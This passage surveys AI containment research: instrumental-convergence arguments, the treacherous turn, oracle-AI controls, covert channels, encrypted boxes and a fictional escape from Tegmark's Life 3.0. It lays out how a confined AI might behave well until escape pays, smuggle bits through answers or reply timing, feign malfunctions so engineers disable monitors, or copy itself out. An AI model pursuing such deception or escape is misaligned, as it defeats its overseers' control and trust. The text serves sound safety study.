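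Omohundro also doubted that barriers would help. He argued that if designers blocked a system's access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do what it couldn't do itself. This shows why a system might look for a way around a barrier, but not that it would find one.

### From goals to containers

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the argument into two general theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, so people can't rely on a machine to become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same things, because those things make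 success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations.

Applied to a confined system, the argument goes as follows:

1. The system has a final goal that reaches some way into the future, and it chooses actions that make success more likely.
2. For most such goals, success is more likely if the system keeps running, keeps its goal and has more resources.
3. The keepers can switch the system off, change its goal and limit its resources.
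4. So, for most such goals, getting out of the keepers' control would make success more likely.

Self-preservation gives the system a reason to leave only if its keepers might switch it off too soon, and even then sending out a copy may be enough. Bostrom notes that software that can duplicate itself may place little value on any particular piece of hardware. He thinks that for such agents, keeping the same goal is more fundamental than survival. Suppose the keepers of a program that searches for proofs plan to retrain it on Monday to write advertisements. The program will keep running, but nothing in the building will be searching for proofs. It therefore has a reason to get a copy out by Sunday, and if it succeeds, what happens to the original matters little to its goal.

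Even a system with friendly keepers has a reason to leave, because there are more resources outside. A program that calculates the digits of pi, for example, can use only the processors in its container if it stays. Bostrom adds that gathering more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it or has equally powerful competitors.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults file a tax return to stay out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

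### When an attempt pays

Suppose that a system's utility function gives 10 to staying confined, 100 to freedom and 0 to being caught and deleted by its keepers. An escape attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected utility of 100p, so trying to escape is better than staying when p is above 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected utility of an attempt is only 5, so the system does better to stay confined.

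Now suppose the chance is 30 per cent today but will be 90 per cent in a year, because the keepers will have come to trust the system and connected it to more equipment. An attempt today is worth 30 and an attempt next year is worth 90, so a patient system behaves well for a year. The keepers might replace it in the meantime. If replacement is worth 0, waiting is still better as long as the system has more than a one in three chance of lasting the year, and good behaviour makes that more likely.

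In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this pattern the treacherous turn. His 2012 paper describes a simpler version, in which a machine that calculates pi cooperates with people because that gets it the most digits. Once it expects to get more digits by destroying people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". This machine need not have deceived anyone, since its goal favoured cooperation until the situation changed. But a patient system foresees the change and has a reason to hide it.

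A year of good behaviour therefore rules out impatient systems and those that overrate their chances, but it doesn't help the keepers distinguish a harmless system from a patient, dangerous one, since both would have a clean record. If they thought at the start that the dangerous kind was half as likely as the harmless kind, they should still think so a year later. They can learn more from a honeypot, a planted opportunity to break a rule, which makes the chance of success look high when it is zero. But this works only if the system can't tell that the opportunity is fake.

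The 10 per cent threshold comes from the numbers in the example. If S is the value of staying, F the value of freedom and C the value of getting caught, an attempt pays when p is greater than (S − C)/(F − C), provided that F is larger than C. Other values give very different results:

| Case | Staying | Freedom | Getting caught | An attempt pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
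| Original example | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Goal almost satisfied inside | 98 | 100 | 0 | 98% |
| Task ends today, so freedom adds nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | never pays |
| Getting caught is much worse | 10 | 100 | −100 | 55% |
| Keepers return the system to its container unharmed | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0% |

Short-term goals often belong in the third row. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or develop new technology would delay the milk.

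The argument is less simple for easily satisfied goals. Bostrom points out that an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources for ever to check that it had made 32. Each check makes it only slightly more certain, but if checking has no downside, it has no reason to stop. Escaping from a guarded laboratory does have a downside, because the system may get caught. If it is already 99.9 per cent sure of its paperclips, it should risk everything for complete certainty only if the attempt is more than 99.9 per cent likely to succeed. A modest goal therefore protects the keepers only while they also guard the laboratory.

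The value of staying also depends on what the keepers intend. A system that expects them to delete it next week may see almost no value in staying, in which case even a tiny chance of freedom is worth taking.

### What Turner and his colleagues proved

These numbers are invented, and someone could as easily invent others. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues tried to show mathematically that most goals favour keeping one's options open. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a simplified version of their theorems.

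An agent moves among a finite number of states, and each state s gives it a reward R(s). A reward that comes t steps later counts for γᵗ as much, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. V*(s) is the largest total the agent can collect if it starts from s and acts perfectly. Turner and his colleagues define the power of a state as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average covers all the reward functions that the agent might have, weighted by how likely they are. Power is thus a measure of how well the agent could do from then on, whatever it turned out to want. They subtract R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

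Let F(s) be the set of futures that the agent can bring about from s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if, after swapping the names of some states, every future open from s′ is also open from s. The first theorem is that in this case

Power(s) ≥ₘₒₛₜ Power(s′).

The small "most" means that if we start with any belief about the agent's rewards that covers finitely many reward functions, and shuffle which state gets which reward in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled beliefs give s more power as give s′ more power. The second theorem is about actions. If two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the first region contains a copy of the second, then the first action is at least as likely to be the best one, in the same "most" sense.

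For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for ever or enter a hall with three rooms, choose one and stay there for ever. The four endings have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent is patient enough to ignore the extra step through the hall. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 6 give the highest reward to shutdown and 18 give it to one of the rooms, so the agent keeps running in three-quarters of the cases. With 99 rooms, it would keep running in 99 per cent of cases.

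The theorems assume that the agent acts perfectly and that it receives rewards for the states it reaches, which add up over time. The result about shutdown also assumes that shutdown is a single state the agent can't leave. Turner and his colleagues only conjectured that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

The theorems give more support to the claim that a system would avoid shutdown when it safely can than to the claim that it would risk a breakout. An escape attempt may fail and end in deletion, so no plan that starts with one can copy the future in which the system certainly stays put. The region that follows the attempt therefore doesn't contain a copy of the region inside the container.

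### Having a reason and acting on it

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has denied that intelligence brings a wish to survive. In his view, people have that wish because evolution gave it to them, and a machine would have it only if someone built it in. This is a good objection to films in which computers come to fear death, but Omohundro's robot has no such fear and Bostrom's argument doesn't require it. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) repeats a reply from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Designers can try to build exceptions. An article in Scientific American describes one, a machine that is unsure what people value and so benefits when they switch it off.

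Other critics accept that survival and resources would be useful to most agents, but deny that most agents would therefore pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a confined system might never try to get free, even if freedom would be useful to it. Some reply that a superintelligence could get such things with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so anyone who says this is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

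Gallow then tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds that it is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later.

He illustrates the second with an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first. Keeping its desires leaves two possible results, and changing them leaves one. If the agent's values for the three results are independent random draws from the same range, there is a two-in-three chance that the best result is one it can reach only by keeping its desires. This supports Bostrom's claim about protecting goals.

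The third bias doesn't amount to self-preservation. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. More possible plans start with roulette, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than take the safe option. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to pick either.

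Thorstad makes a similar point about how much power an agent would seek. He has plenty of use for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems do not show this, because an agent with more power in Turner's sense is only better placed to achieve its goals, and its goal might be to save the whales.

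Thorstad also challenges the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, and it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown has only one.

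His last objection is that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about what the agent will do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a robber. His upbringing made his actual values likely, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him more dangerous.

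This seems to me the most serious problem with using the theorems as a forecast, because developers don't pick goals at random. But this problem doesn't show that training produces good goals. Thorstad thinks that a system with imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data could still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As part of his evidence, he reports that the language model GPT-4o, when he asked it, rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act in a real one.

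In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts the machine's abilities rather than its motives, objecting that great intelligence need not bring great power. He also thinks it would be easy to put a device inside a robot, out of the robot's reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. Such a device would make an escape less likely to succeed, perhaps so unlikely that an attempt wouldn't be worthwhile. But it can't destroy a copy of the system on another machine, and a patient system would give nobody a reason to send the signal until it had made such a copy.

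### How much of the thesis survives

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a partial defence against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney compares situations by the gambles they let an agent choose from, such as a 60 per cent chance of one outcome and a 40 per cent chance of another. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same gambles and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose the situation that gives it more power. If the larger set of gambles extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set and would even accept a small enough risk to get it.

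Survival roughly fits this definition. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent can usually get the same result by staying idle, so survival adds options without removing any. Gallow reaches a different conclusion partly because he lets the agent care about how a result comes about. For his agent, "switched off" and "running but idle" are different outcomes, so neither set of options contains the other. Tarsney's assumption seems better for the goals people usually give machines, because a chess program whose only goals concern its games has no reason to distinguish between being off and being idle. Gallow's is more natural for goals drawn from the full range of possible desires.

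Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and gives the other nine equal chances. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 25 per cent chance, leaving each of the others with a one-in-twelve chance. An agent that values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 expects 1 from the first option and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects about 0.11 and 0.25. The two agents want different kinds of power, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about their goals.

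The prediction becomes much firmer if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt required very large sacrifices. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things. This matters for containment because escaping rarely gives an AI near-absolute power. A copy on a rented server has more options than its confined original, but somebody has to pay for the server, and its former keepers may come looking for it.

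Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Their goals may turn out to be safe, or training may produce faults of its own.

### When training turns a means into an end

In the arguments so far, survival is only a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe how training could lead a system to value a means as an end. Developers often train a system by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer and inferring a reward function from the answers. But people may prefer something because of what it leads to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant watching her may wrongly conclude that she likes the taste.

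Even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the result. Marklund and colleagues use a simple world with three states, and the numbers here are added for illustration. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0, where each step gives it a 1 per cent chance of reaching a "means" state worth −1. From there it can go on to an "end" state worth 100, then return to the ordinary state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

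Now suppose the inferred reward for the means is 2 instead of −1. Full rounds then appear to earn 1 a step, but staying at the means forever appears to earn 2. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst average possible in this world. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on its way to a key but stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

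Marklund and colleagues apply this to shutdown with a hypothetical example, which they neither prove nor test. If people want a system to shut down and training therefore rewards steps towards shutdown, the system might stay on to keep taking those steps and collecting the reward. They describe this as self-preservation becoming an end in itself, but the system in the example values the steps, and staying on is still a means to more of them.

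If people prefer behaviour in which a system keeps running, because a running system gets more work done, training might lead it by the same mechanism to value running for its own sake. A modest task would then offer the keepers less protection. The paperclip agent that was 99.9 per cent satisfied inside its container would still value more years of operation after finishing its 32 paperclips, and it would have a reason to leave if it expected its keepers to switch it off then.

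## 2010 to 2012: Simulated worlds, question-answering machines and narrow channels

In October 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed hiding the outside world from a confined AI, since an AI has a reason to leave its container only if it suspects that there is somewhere else to go. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of his talk, lists his four rules: create the AI in a simulated world, allow "no red pills", give it no external input, and go slow. (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill gets people out of a simulated world.) Chalmers called the result a leakproof singularity. "Singularity" here means roughly what Good had called an explosion, in which machines design ever better machines.

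The simulated world would run on an ordinary computer and have its own laws of nature. The AI systems in it could do whatever they liked, including building cleverer successors, while people watched from outside. If the systems turned out to be benign, people could let them into our world in stages, starting with limited communication. People could learn more by watching these systems than by watching one in a locked room with a terminal, because systems that had never heard of their keepers would have no one to deceive. A patient system that knew about its keepers might behave well only until it could escape.

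By the time he published the argument in 2010, Chalmers had decided that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. A simulated world is no use to people unless they look at it, and looking lets information out. People will also presumably keep some way to let the systems out, since many of the benefits depend on that. A system that could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure if they released it. It might not even have to talk. If it had read enough human writing to understand how people think, it could behave in whatever way would make the people watching decide to let it out.

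The keepers would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well. That is hard because they design the world, and an inhabitant could learn about them from its design. If every distance in the simulation were a whole multiple of the same tiny length, for example, an inhabitant might wonder whether programmers had made its world. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence might look for ways out even if it thought only that designers might exist. In the talk, he had ruled out external input altogether, but in the published version he called only for keeping it to a minimum.

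Chalmers still thought simulated worlds were worth building, because they might hold early, weaker systems long enough for people to study them. He also warned that if the inhabitants are conscious, switching off their world would be a kind of genocide, so the keepers might have to slow the simulation down instead. His rule about input looks much harder to follow now than in 2010. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models already contain information about people before anyone can put them in a simulated world.

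### The oracle and its controls

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) accepts that an oracle AI will answer people's questions and looks for ways to limit the damage. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, explains why a safe oracle might be an easier goal than a safe machine that acts for itself. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would want to give an independent machine different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. They would still ask it different questions, and an accurate answer can help someone do something terrible.

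The oracle is physically confined in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. It has no arms or other manipulators, and as little control as possible over anything with moving parts, so that it can't build things. The cage can stand in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a willing keeper can set off. (Armstrong later worked on making a machine indifferent to such explosives.) According to *Risks and mitigation strategies*, "dumb" precautions are more promising than clever ones, since an oracle might hack an advanced lock, but without limbs it can't break down a wall.

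These measures make it much harder for a keeper to connect the oracle to the outside by accident, but they do not stop a keeper from building something the oracle describes. The explosives also work only if a keeper is willing to use them. *Risks and mitigation strategies* warns that an oracle might become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off.

Other controls limit what passes between the oracle and its keepers. One option is to allow the oracle only three answers: yes, no and undetermined. That rules out flattery, bargaining and most of what the players tried in the AI-box games. *Thinking inside the box* also proposes banning long, undirected conversations, in which the oracle can change the subject, find out what its keeper cares about and come back to it later. A keeper who asks only a prepared list of questions about alloys gives it far fewer chances to do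 this, though the oracle still affects the outside world when the keeper uses the alloy it recommends.

The keepers can also reset the oracle after each answer to the state it was in before the question. This prevents some long-term plans, because the oracle can't remember what it has learnt about a keeper or which argument nearly worked. But a keeper who remembers 500 good answers trusts the oracle more, even though the oracle has no record of them. The keepers may also restore its memory by accident, for example by describing its last answer in their next question.

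The controls also include nested virtual worlds, in which the oracle runs on a simulated computer inside another simulated computer. If it breaks out of the inner one, it is still inside the outer one, and the keepers may notice the break before the oracle reaches real hardware. This could work against an oracle that exploits software faults, but not against one that works through people, because any answer a real keeper reads has already passed through every layer.

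*Risks and mitigation strategies* treats limiting what the oracle learns as less promising, although Chalmers had thought this essential. An oracle can infer a great deal from any question, and people can't measure how much they have revealed. The disagreement arises partly because people can watch a simulated world without sending anything into it, but they have to tell an oracle what they want to know before it is useful.

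### Catching an oracle that lies

If the keepers ask only questions that they could answer themselves given enough time, they can check a random sample of the oracle's answers. They have to choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because if it could guess which answers they would check, it could be honest in those and lie in the rest. *Risks and mitigation strategies* suggests that a thousand thorough checks would give a fairly good estimate of how trustworthy the oracle is, however many questions it had answered.

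That is true of the rate of bad answers. If more than 0.3 per cent of the answers were bad, the chance that a random thousand would all pass is less than 5 per cent. But if the oracle has given a million answers, a rate of 0.3 per cent still allows 3,000 bad ones, and one may be enough. An oracle that tells a single lie in a million answers has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting it past a thousand random checks. Random checking therefore protects against an oracle that is careless or lies often, but does little against one that saves its lie for the most important question, and nothing against true answers chosen for their effect on the keepers.

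The keepers could also set out honeypots, such as extra computing power that the oracle is ordered not to use. *Risks and mitigation strategies* considers these important during early development but almost useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap. It compares them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which was a worthwhile test only because Adam and Eve were not cleverer than God.

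Lastly, the keepers could put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate with each other. The oracles would then all have to tell the same lie to deceive the keepers. Suppose the question is which of a thousand compounds will work, and two oracles each pick a wrong one at random. They will agree only once in 999 times. But if the question has a yes-or-no answer, two oracles that lie will always agree, because there is only one lie to tell. So the short answers that protect keepers from persuasion also make it much harder for them to catch a lie by comparing answers. Even with longer answers, oracles might choose the same lie because it is the obvious one. Schroeder de Witt cites several recent studies in which language models were good at making the same choice in coordination games.

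### What "stay in the box" would have to mean

All these controls work from outside. Giving the oracle a rule to stay in its box would be simpler, but *Thinking inside the box* finds that every part of that rule is hard to define.

First, the rule has to specify what must stay. If it covers only the machine in the bunker, the oracle can send a copy of its program elsewhere without breaking the rule. If it also covers copies, it has to define how similar a program must be to count as one. A successor that the oracle wrote from scratch, with the same goals but completely different code, might not count.

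The box needs a definition as well. If the designers define it as the space inside a set of walls, the oracle might advise its keepers to build the walls further out, gaining room and equipment without ever leaving. If they define it by map coordinates, the oracle needs reliable information about its location, which a program on a simulated computer may not have. *Risks and mitigation strategies* concludes that the biggest challenge for such rules is giving the machine a correct understanding of space and time, after which many other restrictions would be easy to add.

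"Staying in" may be the hardest part to define. If the oracle leaves the box whenever information from it gets out, it breaks the rule every time it answers. If information doesn't count, the oracle can print its own code as an answer without breaking the rule, and somebody can type that code into another computer. The designers want a rule that permits useful answers and forbids harmful influence, but if they could define harmful influence precisely enough for a machine, they would have little need for the box.

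*Thinking inside the box* suggests an "only one copy" signal as a partial remedy for copying. The designers make the program depend on a signal that only one copy can receive, so any other copy, such as a backup that a careless keeper took home, would do nothing. The signal would be less effective against people who want a copy to run, since they might remove the part of the program that waits for it, much as people remove copy protection from games. A successor written by the oracle might not include that part at all.

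Designers could avoid definitions altogether by training the oracle, rewarding it when it behaves as they want. *Risks and mitigation strategies* says this is much easier than specifying exactly what the machine should value, but makes it much harder to check what the machine has learnt. An oracle that has stayed in its box throughout training may have learnt to stay there always, or only while its trainers are watching.

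### What short answers can carry

An answer chosen from *n* possible answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information. A choice between yes, no and undetermined carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The table assumes that ordinary text takes eight bits per character.

| Form of answer | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Most bits in 1,000 answers | Characters of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
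| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 | 1,585 | about 200 |
| Probability to three digits | 1,000 | 9.97 | 9,966 | about 1,250 |

A thousand three-way answers could therefore spell out two or three short sentences. One of the games Tuxedage played as the machine ran to about 13,000 words. At six characters a word, that much text would take about 394,000 three-way answers, or nine months at one answer a minute, day and night. Compression would shorten this, but an oracle limited to such answers can't persuade its keepers to release it in a single evening.

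In practice the hidden message would usually be shorter still. An oracle that used every answer to spell out a message would get most of the questions wrong, and the keepers would notice. It could safely use only the answers they can't check. If they can't check one answer in ten, a thousand three-way answers would carry about 158 bits, or 20 characters. Somebody would also have to be looking for the message to read it, since a keeper who writes "yes, no, no" in a notebook isn't likely to see it as a letter of the alphabet.

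But the keepers may leave a wider channel open without noticing. If the oracle can choose which second of a minute to reply in, its timing carries up to 5.9 bits, nearly four times as much as the three-way answer. The keepers can close this channel by releasing every answer exactly a minute after the question.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very strict design, an oracle that answers only yes or no and returns to its starting state after every answer. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, asked whether such an oracle could smuggle out a message over many answers. The oracle can't remember how much of the message it has sent. But it is the same program each time, so it may compose the same message each time, and it could work out its place in the message from a clue in the question, such as a date. Häggström concluded that smuggling might be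 possible in principle, but it was unclear whether it could work in practice.

### Why a small channel doesn't make the answers safe

These calculations concern messages hidden in the answers. An oracle may not need to hide one, because the keeper already knows from the question how to act on the answer. If a keeper asks whether to open a valve, the oracle can get it opened by answering "yes", which takes only one bit.

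Suppose engineers designing a water pump ask the oracle twenty questions, each a choice between two versions of a part. There are 2²⁰ possible pumps, or just over a million. If the engineers tossed a coin for each part, they would have about a one-in-a-million chance of building any particular pump. If one of those pumps does something dangerous that nobody has foreseen, the oracle needs only 20 bits to make sure they build it.

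More generally, *k* yes-or-no answers can make any result at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be if the keepers tossed coins instead of asking the oracle. One answer can at most double the danger, and twenty can multiply it by about a million. So a narrow channel protects keepers who ask very few questions, provided that coin tosses would have been safe enough. It doesn't protect people who use an oracle every day to design things, which is what most people would want an oracle for.

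Schroeder de Witt makes a related point about leaks of confidential data. We can draw a conclusion about harm from a limit on the number of bits only if at least one of these is also true: the sender isn't choosing strategically what to leak, the sender and receiver don't share enough background to settle on the same damaging fact, or the channel is too small to convey even that fact. The last is hardly possible if the fact is a plain yes or no. Schroeder de Witt has in mind a program with an accomplice outside, but an oracle doesn't need one, because its keepers agree on the meaning of each answer by asking the question. Later designers instead tried to remove the oracle's motive to do harm, for instance by rewarding it only for answers that nobody reads.

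### Yampolskiy's safe questions

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn Chalmers's ideal into a protocol that a laboratory could follow. He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge has approved the exchange. His later essay *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

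Unlike Lampson's rules, this definition covers what the AI tells its keeper. But the definition relies on the authority's judgement, so an AI that persuades the authority to authorise its release doesn't count as having escaped.

Yampolskiy graded communication into levels, from unrestricted contact down to no input or output. He proposed "safe questions" for the levels in between. Each possible answer must be equally likely to be right, and a person must be able to work out the answer without the AI. The answer should also fit in a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

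His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist has no reason to prefer either, and so asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one of them works, the scientist would find it after four and a half years on average by tossing a coin, after three years with an honest AI, and after six with a lying one. The AI can therefore waste at most three years. That is a serious loss when people are dying of cancer, but the scientist would run the same risk by tossing a coin.

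The example works because the scientist has already reduced the problem to two options and will test whichever one the AI picks. Few important questions come in that form. If the scientist has ten thousand compounds, finding the right one takes about fourteen yes-or-no answers, and with that many answers the AI can make an unlikely result thousands of times more likely. Yampolskiy wanted a group of experts to review the questions, but each question in the series might look harmless on its own. The keepers would also be under pressure to relax the rules, because a laboratory whose AI has just saved it three years of work will want to ask something more ambitious.

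Yampolskiy also proposed that only unintelligent programs with no means of releasing the AI should supervise it, maintain it or deal with it. He worried, among other things, that an AI might unsettle a human guard without arguing for release, for example by showing a religious guard the contradictions in a sacred text. A simple program has no beliefs to unsettle, but it may have faults, and people still have to write it, repair it and read what it passes on. Yampolskiy thought secure long-term confinement was unlikely, and hoped the protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

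### Running an AI under encryption

In 2010 the computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed confining an AI with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with scrambled data without unscrambling it. The computer turns encrypted inputs into encrypted outputs, and only someone with the secret key can read them. If the AI runs entirely in this form, the hardware behaves the same way whatever the AI is thinking, so the AI can't use the processor's heat or the fan to send signals. This deals with the covert channels that had worried Lampson, provided that the encryption holds and the key is kept far away.

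Christiano wanted to use the box to get a safe AI out of a dangerous one. The keepers ask the dangerous AI to write a new AI that can pass an automatic test of friendliness. When time is up, they destroy the dangerous AI and test the new one, still under encryption. They then decrypt a single bit that tells them whether it passed. If it did, they run the new AI and decrypt only its output. Nobody reads any message from the dangerous AI, so it has no chance to persuade anyone.

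Nobody had such a test, and Christiano accepted that writing one was probably extremely difficult. The box would also work for any other problem whose answers a program can check, such as factorising a large number. His follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagines a genie that wants to destroy civilisation and can speak only through a filter its owner controls. The filter can block harmful messages it detects, but it can't force the genie to send anything useful.

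Homomorphic encryption was very slow in 2010, and its security rested on unproved mathematical assumptions. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes a later attempt, which its author began preparing in September 2023. Encryption has perfect secrecy if no amount of computing power can break it. Somebody still has to keep the key. Although the encrypted AI can't talk to the keyholder, colleagues can, and a laboratory that has paid for a very expensive machine and received one bit from it may be tempted to decrypt the rest.

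## From 2014: Getting the hardware moved, opened or destroyed as a way out

The designers of oracles and simulated worlds mostly planned for a confined machine that was working. When a machine breaks down, people who would never agree to release it may still take it apart, send it elsewhere or scrap it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that a confined system might break down on purpose.

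He considered a laboratory that keeps a superintelligence in complete isolation and only studies it. Like Chalmers, he argued that the isolation ends as soon as anyone looks. An observer can learn something even from the traces a system leaves after a shutdown, and a system that expects to be observed can choose its behaviour to influence the observer. For example, it might "malfunction" in whatever way makes people most likely to switch it back on or to build another superintelligence with similar goals.

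In that passage, the fault has its effect through what people decide afterwards. Bostrom described the repair itself in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. In his example, the system pretends to malfunction, the programmers open it up and read the source code to see what went wrong, and "the manipulation can take place". He didn't explain how reading code could manipulate anyone.

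### What changes when someone opens the machine

Engineers looking for a fault read far more of the system's output than its keepers normally would. One megabyte of error logs holds eight million bits, which an oracle limited to yes or no would take about fifteen years to send at one answer a minute. The system has also influenced the evidence that the engineers use to explain the fault. If the logs make a safety monitor look like the cause of a crash, for example, the engineers may switch the monitor off.

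A repair also brings in people who don't normally deal with the system, and they may need to suspend some of the container's rules. They might open a locked cabinet, or plug in their own test equipment and later take it out of the room.

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock and colleagues require that a programmer who inspects a system's state see the actual computation, which would stop the system from faking the display. But a system that expected an inspection could still run a particular computation because someone would see it, and the engineers could then draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate display.

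Faking a fault is attractive mainly because it carries little risk. Keepers who catch a system breaking out will probably delete it, but they usually repair and restart a machine that seems faulty. The attempt can therefore be worthwhile even if its chance of success is very small.

The system has to predict how engineers will react to a fault it may never have seen anyone repair, and if it breaks down too often, the laboratory may replace it. Most faults will be genuine. A laboratory with a rule to treat every failed fan as an attack would get little done, and its staff would soon ignore the rule.

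The keepers can treat a fault as possible manipulation without assuming it is. They can cut the power before opening the cabinet, then run an ordinary test program on the machine with the AI removed. If the test program fails too, the hardware is probably at fault, and nobody needs to read the AI's memory. If it passes, a small group can examine the AI's logs under the same rules that apply to its answers, while someone who hasn't read them decides whether to relax any safeguard. This takes longer than an ordinary repair, and the keepers will be under the most pressure to skip it when the machine is most useful.

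### Moved to another machine, or carried out of the building

A system that can't escape a strong container may do better to get moved to a weak one. The 2017 *Guidelines* by Babcock and colleagues distinguish light, medium and heavy containment, because stronger security makes a system harder to use. A laboratory with all three will naturally put less capable systems in lighter containment. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a system might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to avoid alarming its programmers. Failing them might also get it moved to lighter containment.

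Moving a program usually means copying it, since the old machine keeps its copy until somebody erases it. Bostrom noted that a program that can copy itself has little reason to care about one particular machine. But keepers who think of the AI as the machine in the locked room may guard that machine well and forget about the disk they used for the transfer.

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) tells a fictional story in which a keeper carries home the means of escape. A company team called the Omegas has confined a superintelligence named Prometheus in a building that blocks all wireless signals. Prometheus works out that Steve, a junior member of the team, has recently lost his wife in a traffic accident. One night, while he does routine service work at the terminal, she appears on the screen, looking and sounding as she did in life. She begs him to type "yes" if it is really him, and then to turn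 on the camera.

The next night, at her request, he brings in her old laptop and connects it so that she can recover her memories from it. This seems safe to him because the laptop isn't on the internet and no signal can leave the building. Afterwards he takes it home to watch a video she has left for him. Prometheus has hidden a program on the laptop, much simpler than itself, which reaches the internet through a neighbour's network. The program then helps attack the container from outside, where the defences are weaker, and Prometheus copies itself out.

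Steve makes several small decisions, each of which looks harmless, and carries the laptop through the wall that was supposed to stop the signals. He never agrees to release anything. Tegmark lists precautions the Omegas could have taken, such as having at least two people at the terminal, recording everything that happens there and permanently disabling sound and video. He adds that a persuasive enough machine might win over a whole group. Whatever Steve believed about his wife, a rule that no storage device ever leaves the building would also have defeated this plan.

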